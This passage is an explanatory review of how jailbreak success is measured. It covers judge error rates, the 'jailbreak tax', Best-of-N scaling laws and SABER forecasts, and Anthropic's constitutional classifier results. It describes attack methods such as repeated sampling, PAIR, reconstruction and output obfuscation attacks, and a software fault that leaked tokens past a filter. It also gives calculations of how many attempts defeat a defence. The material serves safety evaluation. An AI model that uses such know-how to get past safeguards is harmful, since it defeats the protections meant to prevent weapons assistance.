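In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found signs of this problem in BoN, which they ran for up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, BoN went from the highest success rate of the attacks they tested to the lowest after they corrected for false positives. BoN's good results in the previous section came from far fewer attempts, but they too depend on a judge that rarely gives false positives. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several responses that the judge accepts for each request, rather than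 stopping at the first.

### How often judges are wrong

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao used the majority label. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, which was trained for this task. The others were small general-purpose models that Gao instructed to act as judges. Precision is the share of the responses a judge marks as successes that really are successes, and recall is the same as the TPR. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, gives the success rate each judge would report for the whole set. The rate by the human labels is 45%.

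| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The same set of responses can produce a success rate from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which removes the false positives. For the HarmBench classifier this gives 44%, close to the human figure. The correction barely changes the rate from Qwen2.5-7B, because nearly all of that judge's errors are missed successes.

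The contest was somewhat uneven. The 596 responses come from a set that the HarmBench team built to validate its own classifier, and Gao did not tune the instructions given to the general-purpose models. Larger models with better instructions do much better. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, five of the six judges ran on the same 27-billion-parameter model, and HarmBench used its own classifier. On one set of 400 human-labelled responses and another of 330, the StrongREJECT instructions agreed with people 89.5% and 93.0% of the time. A newer judge called JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions, reached 92.3% and 95.2%, with an FPR of 5.8% and 3.9%. (The 400 responses come from the team that built JADES, though it also came first on the other set.)

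A poor judge can still agree with people on most responses. The JailbreakBench judge agreed with people on 85.5% of the 330 responses, but more than a third of the responses it marked as successful jailbreaks were failures. Only 73 of the 330 were real successes, so a judge that marked every response as a failure would have agreed with people 78% of the time.

Schwinn and colleagues found judges much less reliable when they checked them against 6,642 human labels. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unaltered requests, and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Averaging the scores of several judges didn't help much, because nearly all the judges sometimes agreed on a wrong answer.

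The same classifier was right 90% of the time in Gao's test but only about half the time here. The way Schwinn and colleagues chose the responses probably explains much of the gap. They asked people to label only those that a StrongREJECT model had already accepted, because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up their budget. This left out the easy cases. Their results show that judges often fail to distinguish a real success from a convincing imitation, but not that judges are wrong half the time in an ordinary test.

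Automated judges can also understate success. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a combination of three judges against 600 human-labelled responses from recent models, including Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The combination wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If those rates held in general, an attack with a true success rate of 50% would score about 39%. The combination missed 33% of jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so a model could look safer on biology than on cybersecurity because of the judges alone.

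*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found an error in the same direction. One person relabelled 618 responses, most of them cases where the automated judge had been inconsistent or had declined to decide, and counted 494 successes to the judge's 402. Because these cases were deliberately hard and only one person labelled them, the size of the gap is weak evidence of how the judge performs on ordinary responses.

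### Grading answers by how useful they are

Scoring a jailbreak by how useful the answer is largely goes back to Souly and colleagues' StrongREJECT, which began with a translation attack much like the one in Nguyen and colleagues' study. In 2023, other researchers reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the responses were mostly vague or incoherent. Many judges at the time gave credit for any response that wasn't an explicit refusal.

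The StrongREJECT formula, given earlier, was meant to fix this. To test it, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses from 0 to 1 and took the median rating. Keyword matching overstated the human score by 0.48 on average. A widely used GPT-4 judge overstated it by 0.21, and OpenAI's moderation tool understated it by 0.16. The StrongREJECT instructions and the HarmBench classifier were both within about 0.01 of the human score.

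Keyword matching also ranked the attacks badly. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the attacks it ranked higher tended to be ranked lower by people. The correlation for the StrongREJECT instructions was 0.85. These checks used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so they don't establish that Qwen3 30B is equally accurate with the same instructions.

Usefulness isn't the right standard for every kind of harm. Someone who asks for bomb-making instructions needs them to be correct, but a threatening letter does harm even if it is badly written. A judge without expert knowledge may also miss errors in a convincing answer. A later section describes Anthropic's system for grading jailbreaks by severity, which goes beyond grading a single answer.

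### Do jailbreaks make the answers worse?

Souly and colleagues suspected that many jailbreaks score badly on usefulness because they damage the model's ability to answer. They tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model with its safety training removed. Dolphin answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any fall in quality must come from the jailbreak. They also gave GPT-4o ordinary exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to lower answer quality the most.

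Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this loss without relying on a judge's opinion. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in biology or maths, and then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals. They define the jailbreak tax as

(baseline accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / baseline accuracy

where the accuracy after the jailbreak covers only questions that the model actually answered. The tax differed enormously between attacks. On school maths problems, PAIR's tax was as high as 91% for Llama 3.1 70B, which means that accuracy fell from about 94% to about 8%. An attack called many-shot jailbreaking cost very little. Attacks with similar success rates often had very different taxes, so the success rate doesn't reveal how good the answers are.

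Nikolić and colleagues also found that the tax was about as high for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as for the smaller ones. A year later, however, researchers at Anthropic found that the tax was lower for more capable Claude models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its baseline performance on average, while Opus 4.6 with its longest thinking time lost 7.7%. With an attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Opus 4.6 lost 2%.

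The choice of attacks may explain some of the disagreement. PAIR uses a second model to rewrite the question, and the target model can't recover information lost in the rewriting, however capable it is. Many of the jailbreaks in the Anthropic study instead give the target model extra work before it can answer, and stronger models do that work more reliably. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

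The loss persists on some tasks. Across all the Claude models, it averaged 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 on an agentic task, the loss averaged 40%. The study covers only one family of models and uses harmless questions in place of harmful ones. Most of its jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current filters. Even so, developers can no longer assume that a jailbroken model will give poor answers, and Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on that assumption in safety arguments.

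### Requests that are not harmful

Even a judge that perfectly identifies whether a model complied gives a misleading success rate if the request was acceptable. Chu and colleagues used 160 questions, ten for each of 16 categories from AI companies' usage policies. With no attack and one response per question, they reported success rates from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B. In some categories, including adult content, the rates reached 80% to 94%.

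Either these models were very unsafe, or many of the questions weren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues' review of the questions, described earlier, supports the second explanation. In the original study, Chu and colleagues noted that jailbreaks succeeded over 80% of the time on political activities with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI prohibits such uses. But most of the questions in that category were borderline or harmless, so the high rate is poor evidence that the models broke the policy.

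Comparisons between categories are also a problem because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate speech. A higher success rate in one category might only mean that its requests are milder.

Other collections have similar faults. Souly and colleagues found that MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 requests, includes one about marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places. Another set includes a question about whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms. A third contains a request for classified information about nuclear weapons. A model should not have that information in its training data, so its failure to answer shows nothing about its safeguards.

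Nguyen and colleagues' 50 requests are mostly clear-cut by comparison, but some overlap despite the earlier screening for duplicates. Three concern breaking into government databases, and three concern making bombs or other explosives. A model that refuses one of these will probably refuse the others on the same topic, so the 50 requests provide somewhat less evidence than 50 unrelated ones would.

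## Repeated sampling and how success grows with the number of attempts

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that an attacker could jailbreak the leading models of the time by repeatedly sending random variations of a harmful request. Their attack, Best-of-N (BoN), continues until a judge accepts a response or the attempts run out. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests, and people reviewed every response that the judge accepted. BoN succeeded on 89% of requests for GPT-4o, 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. With one attempt at each unaltered request, the rates were 0.6% for Claude and 0% for Gemini. The attack also worked on image and speech inputs, and it reached 52% against a version of Llama 3 8B with a defence called circuit breaking.

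On the Claude and GPT models, between 53% and 71% of these successes took no more than 100 attempts. A run of 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost about $9 and reached a 50% success rate.

BoN seems to work mostly by luck. When Hughes and colleagues sent each successful text input another 100 times, it worked only about 30% of the time on average, ranging from 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But varying the request did help. After 500 attempts, the success rate on the strongest text model from each company was 3.5 to 22 times as high as when the same request was resampled unchanged.

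These are 2024 models. BoN did much worse on the newer commercial models in He and colleagues' tests, but those tests used only 20 attempts per request.

### The fitted law

The success rate rose so regularly that Hughes and colleagues could fit it with a simple formula:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

N is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants that differ between models. The left side, −log(ASR), is zero when the success rate is 100% and grows as the rate falls, so the formula describes how quickly the rate approaches 100%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the published rates of 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000 imply that b is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves −log(ASR). By this formula, the rate would be about 62% after 1,000 attempts and 88% after 100,000, though 100,000 attempts is well beyond the range tested.

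When fitted to only the first 1,000 attempts, the law predicted the final success rate, at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and speech, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with a high final rate.

The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened at large N because of how responses were judged. A run stopped as soon as the automatic judge accepted a response. If people later rejected that response, the request counted as a failure, even though attempts remained.

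### Why the average follows a power law

The power law appears only in the average over requests. For a single request with per-attempt success rate p, the probability that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, as the first section showed, and this falls exponentially. At p = 1%, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this exponential pattern for the individual requests in the BoN data.

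It appears because some requests are far harder than others. Imagine a large test in which half the requests have a per-attempt rate of 10%, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on. Each group is half as large as the one before, and its rate is ten times lower. The share of requests still unbroken is then:

| Attempts per request | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still unbroken | 65% | 33% | 16% | 8% |

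Every tenfold increase in attempts halves the unbroken share, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. After 1,000 attempts, the attacker has broken nearly all the requests with rates of 1% or more, and has hardly touched those with rates of 0.01% or less. Ten times as many attempts breaks most of the next group. Because the groups shrink by a constant factor, so does the share that remains. (When that share is small, it almost equals −log(ASR), so both follow the same law.)

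Schaeffer and colleagues prove in general that, for large N, −log(ASR) falls as N^(−b) if the density of per-attempt success rates p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. The shape of the curve at large N therefore depends on how many very hard requests the test contains, and hardly at all on the typical request.

The same result explains one exception, Llama 3 8B, where the success rate rose faster than any power law. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, BoN broke every request on this model within the budget, so no very hard requests were left to slow the average. Hughes and colleagues report a rate of 94% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so some of those breaks may have been errors by the automatic judge.

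### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

If the spread of per-attempt success rates determines the curve, researchers can estimate that spread from a modest number of attempts and then calculate the success rate for larger numbers of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called SABER in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*.

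The method is to make about 100 attempts on every request, count the successes, and assume that the per-attempt success rates, p, follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α / (α + β). Near zero, the density is proportional to p^(α−1), which produces a power law with exponent α.

The fitted α and β are the values that make the observed counts most likely. This method accounts for chance. A request with no successes in 100 attempts may be unbreakable, but a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would also produce no successes 37% of the time.

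The last step is to average (1 − p)^N over the fitted distribution. For large N this gives

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The version that usually predicted best starts from the success rate measured after n attempts:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^α

A larger α means that the unbroken share shrinks faster. (The paper remarks at one point that risk grows quickly when α is small, but its own formula implies the opposite.)

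Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests, using all twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request to measure ASR@1000, then predicted it from 100 attempts. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

The baseline uses each request's observed share of successes as its exact per-attempt success rate, so it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. With BoN's text variations on GPT-4.1 mini, the attack success rate within 1,000 attempts (ASR@1000) was 92.6%, as scored by the HarmBench judge. The baseline predicted 77.2% and SABER predicted 89.4%.

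SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. Using data from 200 attempts per request, it predicted that BoN would need 466 attempts to reach a 95% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B. The actual number was 484.

All these rates come from an automatic judge, so SABER may be accurately predicting the judge's errors along with real successes. Successes also vary in how much they help an attacker. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, *Depth, Not Breadth* counted 67 of 100 requests as broken after 100 attempts. When it required at least one response with usable specifics, the count fell to 24.

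### Why one attack overtakes another

On GPT-4.1 mini, BoN has a lower success rate than an attack called ADV-LLM after one attempt, but a higher one after 15. After 1,000 attempts, BoN reaches 92.6% and ADV-LLM 75.2%, according to the HarmBench judge.

The fitted distributions explain the reversal. For ADV-LLM, Feng and colleagues estimate α = 0.16 and β = 0.44, which gives a mean per-attempt success rate of about 27%. Because both parameters are below 1, most requests have rates near 0 or 100%. For BoN, α = 0.37 and β = 2.14, so the mean is only about 15%, but fewer requests have rates very close to zero, so extra attempts raise the overall success rate more.

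### A worked example

Take α = 0.4 and β = 4, which Feng and colleagues use in a simulation. The mean per-attempt rate is 0.4 / 4.4, or about 9%. Since Γ(4.4) / Γ(4) is about 1.69,

ASR@100 ≈ 1 − 1.69 × 100^(−0.4) ≈ 73%

ASR@1000 ≈ 1 − 1.69 × 1000^(−0.4) ≈ 89%

If every request had the same 9% chance of success per attempt, ASR@100 would be above 99.9%. It is much lower here because about 30% of the requests have per-attempt rates below 1%, and about 12% have rates below 0.1%. Because of these hard requests, the attacker would need to go from 1,000 attempts per request to about 6,600 to raise the success rate from 89% to 95%.

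### What a tenfold cut achieves

Suppose a developer adds a defence that cuts every per-attempt rate in this example by 90%. The mean falls from 9% to 0.9%, and ASR@100 falls from about 73% to about 40%. But an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts instead of 100 brings the success rate back to about 73%.

This happens because, for small p,

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

so the result depends only on the product of p and N. A request with a 1% rate has a 63.4% chance of breaking within 100 attempts, and one with a 0.1% rate has a 63.2% chance of breaking within 1,000. If this is true of each request, it is also true of the average, whatever the distribution of rates. The argument doesn't need the Beta model.

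Feng and colleagues arrive at the same algebra in a different setting. If only a tenth of the inputs in a stream are harmful attempts, N in their formula becomes N/10.

A tenfold cut in the success rate per attempt is still useful because the attacker has to do ten times as much work. How much protection that gives depends on how much money or time the attack takes. Raising the cost of an attack from $9 to $90 would stop very few people, but if each attempt took an expert an hour, the same cut could make the attack impractical.

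When per-attempt success rates start high, a defence can look useful on single attempts but do almost nothing against repeated ones. *Depth, Not Breadth* tested SemanticSmooth, a defence that paraphrases the input, against repeated attempts with a variant of CodeAttack. On Llama 3.1 8B, SemanticSmooth cut the per-attempt rate from about 50% to 33%, but cut ASR@100 only from 95% to 93%. The results on Qwen2.5 7B were similar. On Gemma 2 9B, it cut the per-attempt rate much further, from 52% to 3%, and ASR@100 from 97% to 54%.

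Real defences don't cut every rate by the same factor, so the average per-attempt rate can be a poor guide to how many requests an attacker will break. *Depth, Not Breadth* also compared two defences on Gemma 2 9B, with 100 attempts on each of 100 requests. One was SAGE, which has the target model assess a request before answering it, and the other was a separate classifier that screens the input:

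| Defence | Attempts that failed | Successful attempts (of 10,000) | Requests broken (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 99.8% | 23 | 12 |
| Classifier | 95.6% | 444 | 10 |

With SAGE, about one-twentieth as many attempts succeeded, but the attacker broke at least as many requests. The classifier's failures were concentrated on ten requests, while SAGE's were scattered over twelve. (The gap between ten and twelve is too small to show which defence is better against a persistent attacker.)

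The tenfold argument fails if a defence makes some requests impossible to jailbreak. Feng and colleagues extend their model to cover this case. If a share π of requests have a per-attempt success rate of exactly zero, the overall success rate levels off at 1 − π as attempts increase.

A success rate of zero is hard to establish. If a request fails in all of 100 independent attempts, its per-attempt success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 straight failures, the same upper bound is about 0.03%.

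### Where extrapolation has gone wrong

Feng and colleagues tested whether a Beta distribution fits the data in each of SABER's twelve setups. Nine setups passed, two failed, and one was marginal. SABER still predicted ASR@1000 well in the two that failed, with errors of 0.5 and 2.3 points, perhaps because it starts from a measured success rate and uses the Beta model only for the rest of the curve. The marginal setup had the largest error of the twelve, at about 6 points. The nine passes support the model only modestly, because a test on 159 requests can easily miss a poor fit in the hardest few, which matter most at large N.

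*Depth, Not Breadth* found a worse problem in July 2026, when its authors tried a Beta model on attacks against SAGE. Many requests had never broken, so they added a group with a rate of exactly zero. The fitted model could not reproduce the data used to fit it:

| Target model | Measured ASR@100 | Fitted ASR@100 | Projected ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
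| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

For all three models, the projected rate after 1,000 attempts is lower than the rate already measured after 100, which is impossible. The researchers drew no conclusions about budgets beyond 100 attempts. They attribute the error to using a single Beta distribution, which couldn't represent data where some requests broke on nearly every attempt and many others broke rarely. They also used a different fitting method from SABER's and did not start from the measured rate, so this isn't a direct test of SABER as published.

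When few attempts succeed, estimates can also be too unstable for any method to forecast from reliably. On Gemma, only 22 of the 10,000 attempts in that test succeeded. In a repeat of the test, the per-attempt rate hardly changed, from 0.22% to 0.20%, but ASR@100 fell from 15% to 8%.

*Escaping Alignment* (September 2026) disputes the power law, using a BoN experiment that tried up to 10,000 variations of each of 400 AdvBench requests on two small Qwen models. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at N = 2 to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off, whereas under a power law it should settle at a fixed value. The paper proposes instead that per-attempt success rates are roughly log-normally distributed across requests, which implies fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does.

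This model also made more accurate forecasts. After fitting on up to 100 variations per request, it predicted the share of requests still unbroken at larger budgets to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta model was off by a factor of 1.7 on the smaller Qwen model and 1.9 on the larger. On the smaller model, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, so the choice matters less for moderate extrapolation.

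At very large N, the drifting power law becomes an exponential. *Escaping Alignment* attributes this to the limited number of requests in the test. Once the attacker has probably broken every request but the hardest, the average depends on that one, and the success rate on a single request follows an exponential. With more requests, the change comes later. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation for Llama 3 8B, where the attacker also ran out of hard requests. A sudden rise towards 100% may therefore be due more to the size of the test than to the model.

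The main judge was a serious weakness in this experiment. In a blind check of responses from the smaller Qwen model, only 14% of those that the main judge had marked as jailbreaks were harmful, compared with 79% of those that the HarmBench judge had marked. The new model still forecast better than the Beta model with the HarmBench judge's labels, so its advantage doesn't depend on the main judge, although the measured success rates do.

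When the attack and target resemble those in SABER's tests, these results support using it to extrapolate from 100 attempts to a few hundred, or perhaps 1,000, but not to a million.

### When attempts are not independent

All of these models assume that attempts on a request are independent, with the same chance of success no matter how many earlier attempts failed.

A filter can break this assumption if it always returns the same result for the same input. In one test in *Depth, Not Breadth*, the attacker sent an identical input 100 times for each of 100 requests, and a classifier screened every attempt. The classifier blocked all the attempts for 86 requests, let all of them through for 10, and gave mixed results for the other four. Repeating a blocked input was nearly useless, so the attacker had to vary it to get another real chance.

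Attacks such as PAIR and TAP deliberately make attempts that are not independent, using each response to improve the next attempt. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that their successes came early. With TAP, 247 of 477 successes on Claude Fable 5 came at the first step, as did 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1, and there were far fewer new successes by the third step. Refining the input may soon stop helping. Independent attempts could also produce a similar pattern if some requests were much easier than others, because the easy ones would succeed first. The counts alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

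Providers can also set rate limits, which cap the number of attempts in a given period. A large N then takes longer, but the chance of success per attempt stays the same. If the provider updates its filters in the meantime, later attempts run against a different system.

An account ban has a bigger effect, because later attempts can happen only if the earlier ones didn't trigger it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability d. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

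p / (p + d − pd)

With p = 0.1% and d = 1%, this is about 9%. Without bans, it would approach 100% as the attempts continued.

Bans also change the effect of a tenfold cut in p. If p falls to 0.01%, the chance of success on one account falls from 9% to 1%. The attacker can't make up the difference with more attempts on that account, so they need about ten times as many accounts. The protection then depends on how hard it is to open new accounts and whether the provider can link them to the same person.

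Published best-of-N rates leave out the chance that a provider will close the attacker's account partway through. Hughes and colleagues tried each request up to 10,000 times on commercial models, but some of them worked at Anthropic, and the company gave the project computing credits. An ordinary customer might not be able to make that many attempts. *Escaping Alignment* tested only open-weight models, partly because running the attack on proprietary ones would breach their terms of service. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account to lose, so they can keep trying for as long as they can pay for the computation.

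## How Anthropic reported the effect of its jailbreak filters, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic uses classifiers to block jailbreaks of its Claude models, and since 2025 it has published several figures for how well they work. In January 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a pair of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to less than 5%.

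The filters are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are single attacks that work on most requests in a domain without being rewritten for each one. Making such a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise would need reliable, detailed answers at nearly all of them.

### Training the filters

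Training starts with what Anthropic calls a constitution, a list of rules in plain English for what to allow and what to block. In the chemical weapons version, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, but helping someone purify restricted chemicals is not. A language model with no safety training then writes example requests and responses for the different categories. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, apply known jailbreaks to some of them, and have a model write more attacks. When a new threat appears, they can edit the rules and generate new training data.

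Sharma and colleagues used this data to train two classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. One checks the user's input. The other checks the response as the main model writes it, estimating after every token how likely the full response is to be harmful. If an estimate passes a threshold, the response stops.

One high estimate is enough to end a response, so in practice the highest estimate so far decides the outcome. Training on that rule from the start can be unstable, because each response then corrects the classifier at only one position. Sharma and colleagues therefore phase it in, using

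score = (1 − ω) × (current estimate) + ω × (highest estimate so far)

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

### What a fall from 86% to below 5% means

The two rates come from automated attempts on ten requests about chemical weapons. The 5,681 attempts in the test set used techniques that the researchers had kept out of the filters' training data. An attempt succeeded if the response covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer, including at least two harmful ones.

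In absolute terms, the success rate fell by more than 81 percentage points. As a ratio, it fell by a factor of more than 17. An attacker would care more about the number of extra attempts. Without the filters, one attempt has an 86% chance of success. If each attempt has a 5% chance with them, and attempts are independent, the number needed for the same 86% chance is

ln(1 − 0.86) / ln(1 − 0.05) ≈ 38.3

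or 39 attempts in practice. A script could make that many in minutes, provided nobody closed the account.

The true number of attempts needed could be much lower or higher, because the 5% is an average over many techniques. A technique that usually works would need only one or two attempts, while one that never works would fail no matter how often it was repeated. Sharma and colleagues found that no single transformation of the text got answers to all ten requests.

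The 86% is high partly because of how they chose the attempts. They dropped any that failed on a model with no safety training. They also ran a test on a random tenth of the inputs that human attackers had sent to an earlier version of the filters, and the starting point there was very different:

| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model with no safety training | about 16% |
| Ordinary Claude model | about 14% |
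| With the input filter | 2% |
| With both filters | 0.5% |

In this test, the filters lowered the rate by only 13.5 points, but by a factor of 28. The 81-point drop in the earlier test doesn't mean that version was better, because the two tests used different filters and different definitions of success. Both reductions were large, but they look very different when reported only in points.

The improved filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or 19 more refusals. The rise was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The filters also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

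### What the red-teaming hours covered

People spent thousands of hours attacking an early prototype of Anthropic's filters, not the system that scored below 5%. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and about 183 were active. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of ten target requests it got the model to answer. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the paper's title page gives the figure as "over 3,000" hours.

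Participants submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten requests with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model, and nine contained answers to more than six. When answers had to match the unrestricted model's detail, no report contained answers to more than five requests, and the best participant answered six across all their reports.

The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, a rate Sharma and colleagues call impractically high. The improved filters refused far less, but nobody had put them through the same human test. The thousands of hours of testing and the 0.38-point increase in refusals are therefore results for two different systems.

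The usual definition of attack success rate (ASR) would also have given a much worse result for the filters. At the half-detail standard, four reports contained answers to the hardest request, and more than 30 contained answers to the easiest. Each request had at least one successful attack, so the participants as a group had an ASR of 100%, although none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

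Anthropic's choice to count universal jailbreaks follows from its concern about projects with many steps. In a simplified calculation, Sharma and colleagues give an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If a project needs ten detailed answers, the chance of getting them all is

0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%

This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. A group of attackers could also pool several narrow jailbreaks. Still, an ASR of 100% for 183 people working separately is weak evidence that any one of them could have completed such a project.

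Two other findings affect how far to trust the results. First, many of the highest-scoring responses earned points from the automatic grader for being long and full of general technical detail, but were less useful than an unrestricted answer. This would make the filters look worse than they were. Second, one apparent universal jailbreak worked because a fault in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged a response. Sharma and colleagues left it out of their count because the classifiers had worked correctly, although the fault would have been just as useful to an attacker.

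### The 2026 version

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two kinds of attack that got past the 2025 design, called reconstruction attacks and output obfuscation attacks. Both exploited the fact that each filter saw only half of the exchange. The attacks often made the model's answers worse, too. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions right, but under two of these attacks it got 32.3% and 49%, a jailbreak tax of 56% and 34%.

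Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate filters with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the response together with the input. This was more robust but took 50% more compute, so they added a classifier that uses less compute in front of it. This first classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. Because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal, it can flag a lot of harmless traffic.

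In the production version, a linear probe does the first check. A probe is a simple formula applied to the numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its response, so it costs almost nothing. In an example with Google's Gemma models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate 377,000 operations per token for a probe and 8 billion for a small separate classifier, or about 21,000 times as many. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the decision on those exchanges depends on a weighted average of the two scores:

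final score = 0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score)

Human attackers in a bounty programme tested each design, this time with eight target requests. The researchers counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight requests with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Cost of filters (2025 design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
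|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production version had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on just one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. At the 2025 design's rate, that many attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Pooling the three newer designs gives better evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. The newer approach is probably more robust, but the data can't show that the production version is the best of the three.

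Even this comparison overstates how similar the tests were. The designs protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the target requests and the bounty payments partway through. The attempts also aren't independent, because people build on what they have just tried.

The figure of one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts measures how much searching it took to find an attack, and is not a success rate of 0.0005%. Once found, the attack by definition works on at least six requests out of eight. An attacker who learns it from someone else skips the search, and the person who found it reported spending 30 hours, not 1,736.

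Counts of zero also depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that got the two-stage design to answer all eight requests. Expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. For the production version, Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak after those 1,736 hours.

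Anthropic compares the production version's false refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Most of that improvement seems to have little to do with the new architecture, because the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Anthropic rebuilt it for its own tests and adjusted its threshold. Both intermediate designs also refused less than the final one. The reduction in computation is much clearer. If the rebuilt 2025 design added the same 23.7% to computation as the original, the production filters would add less than 1%.

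### The Fable 5 bypass

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

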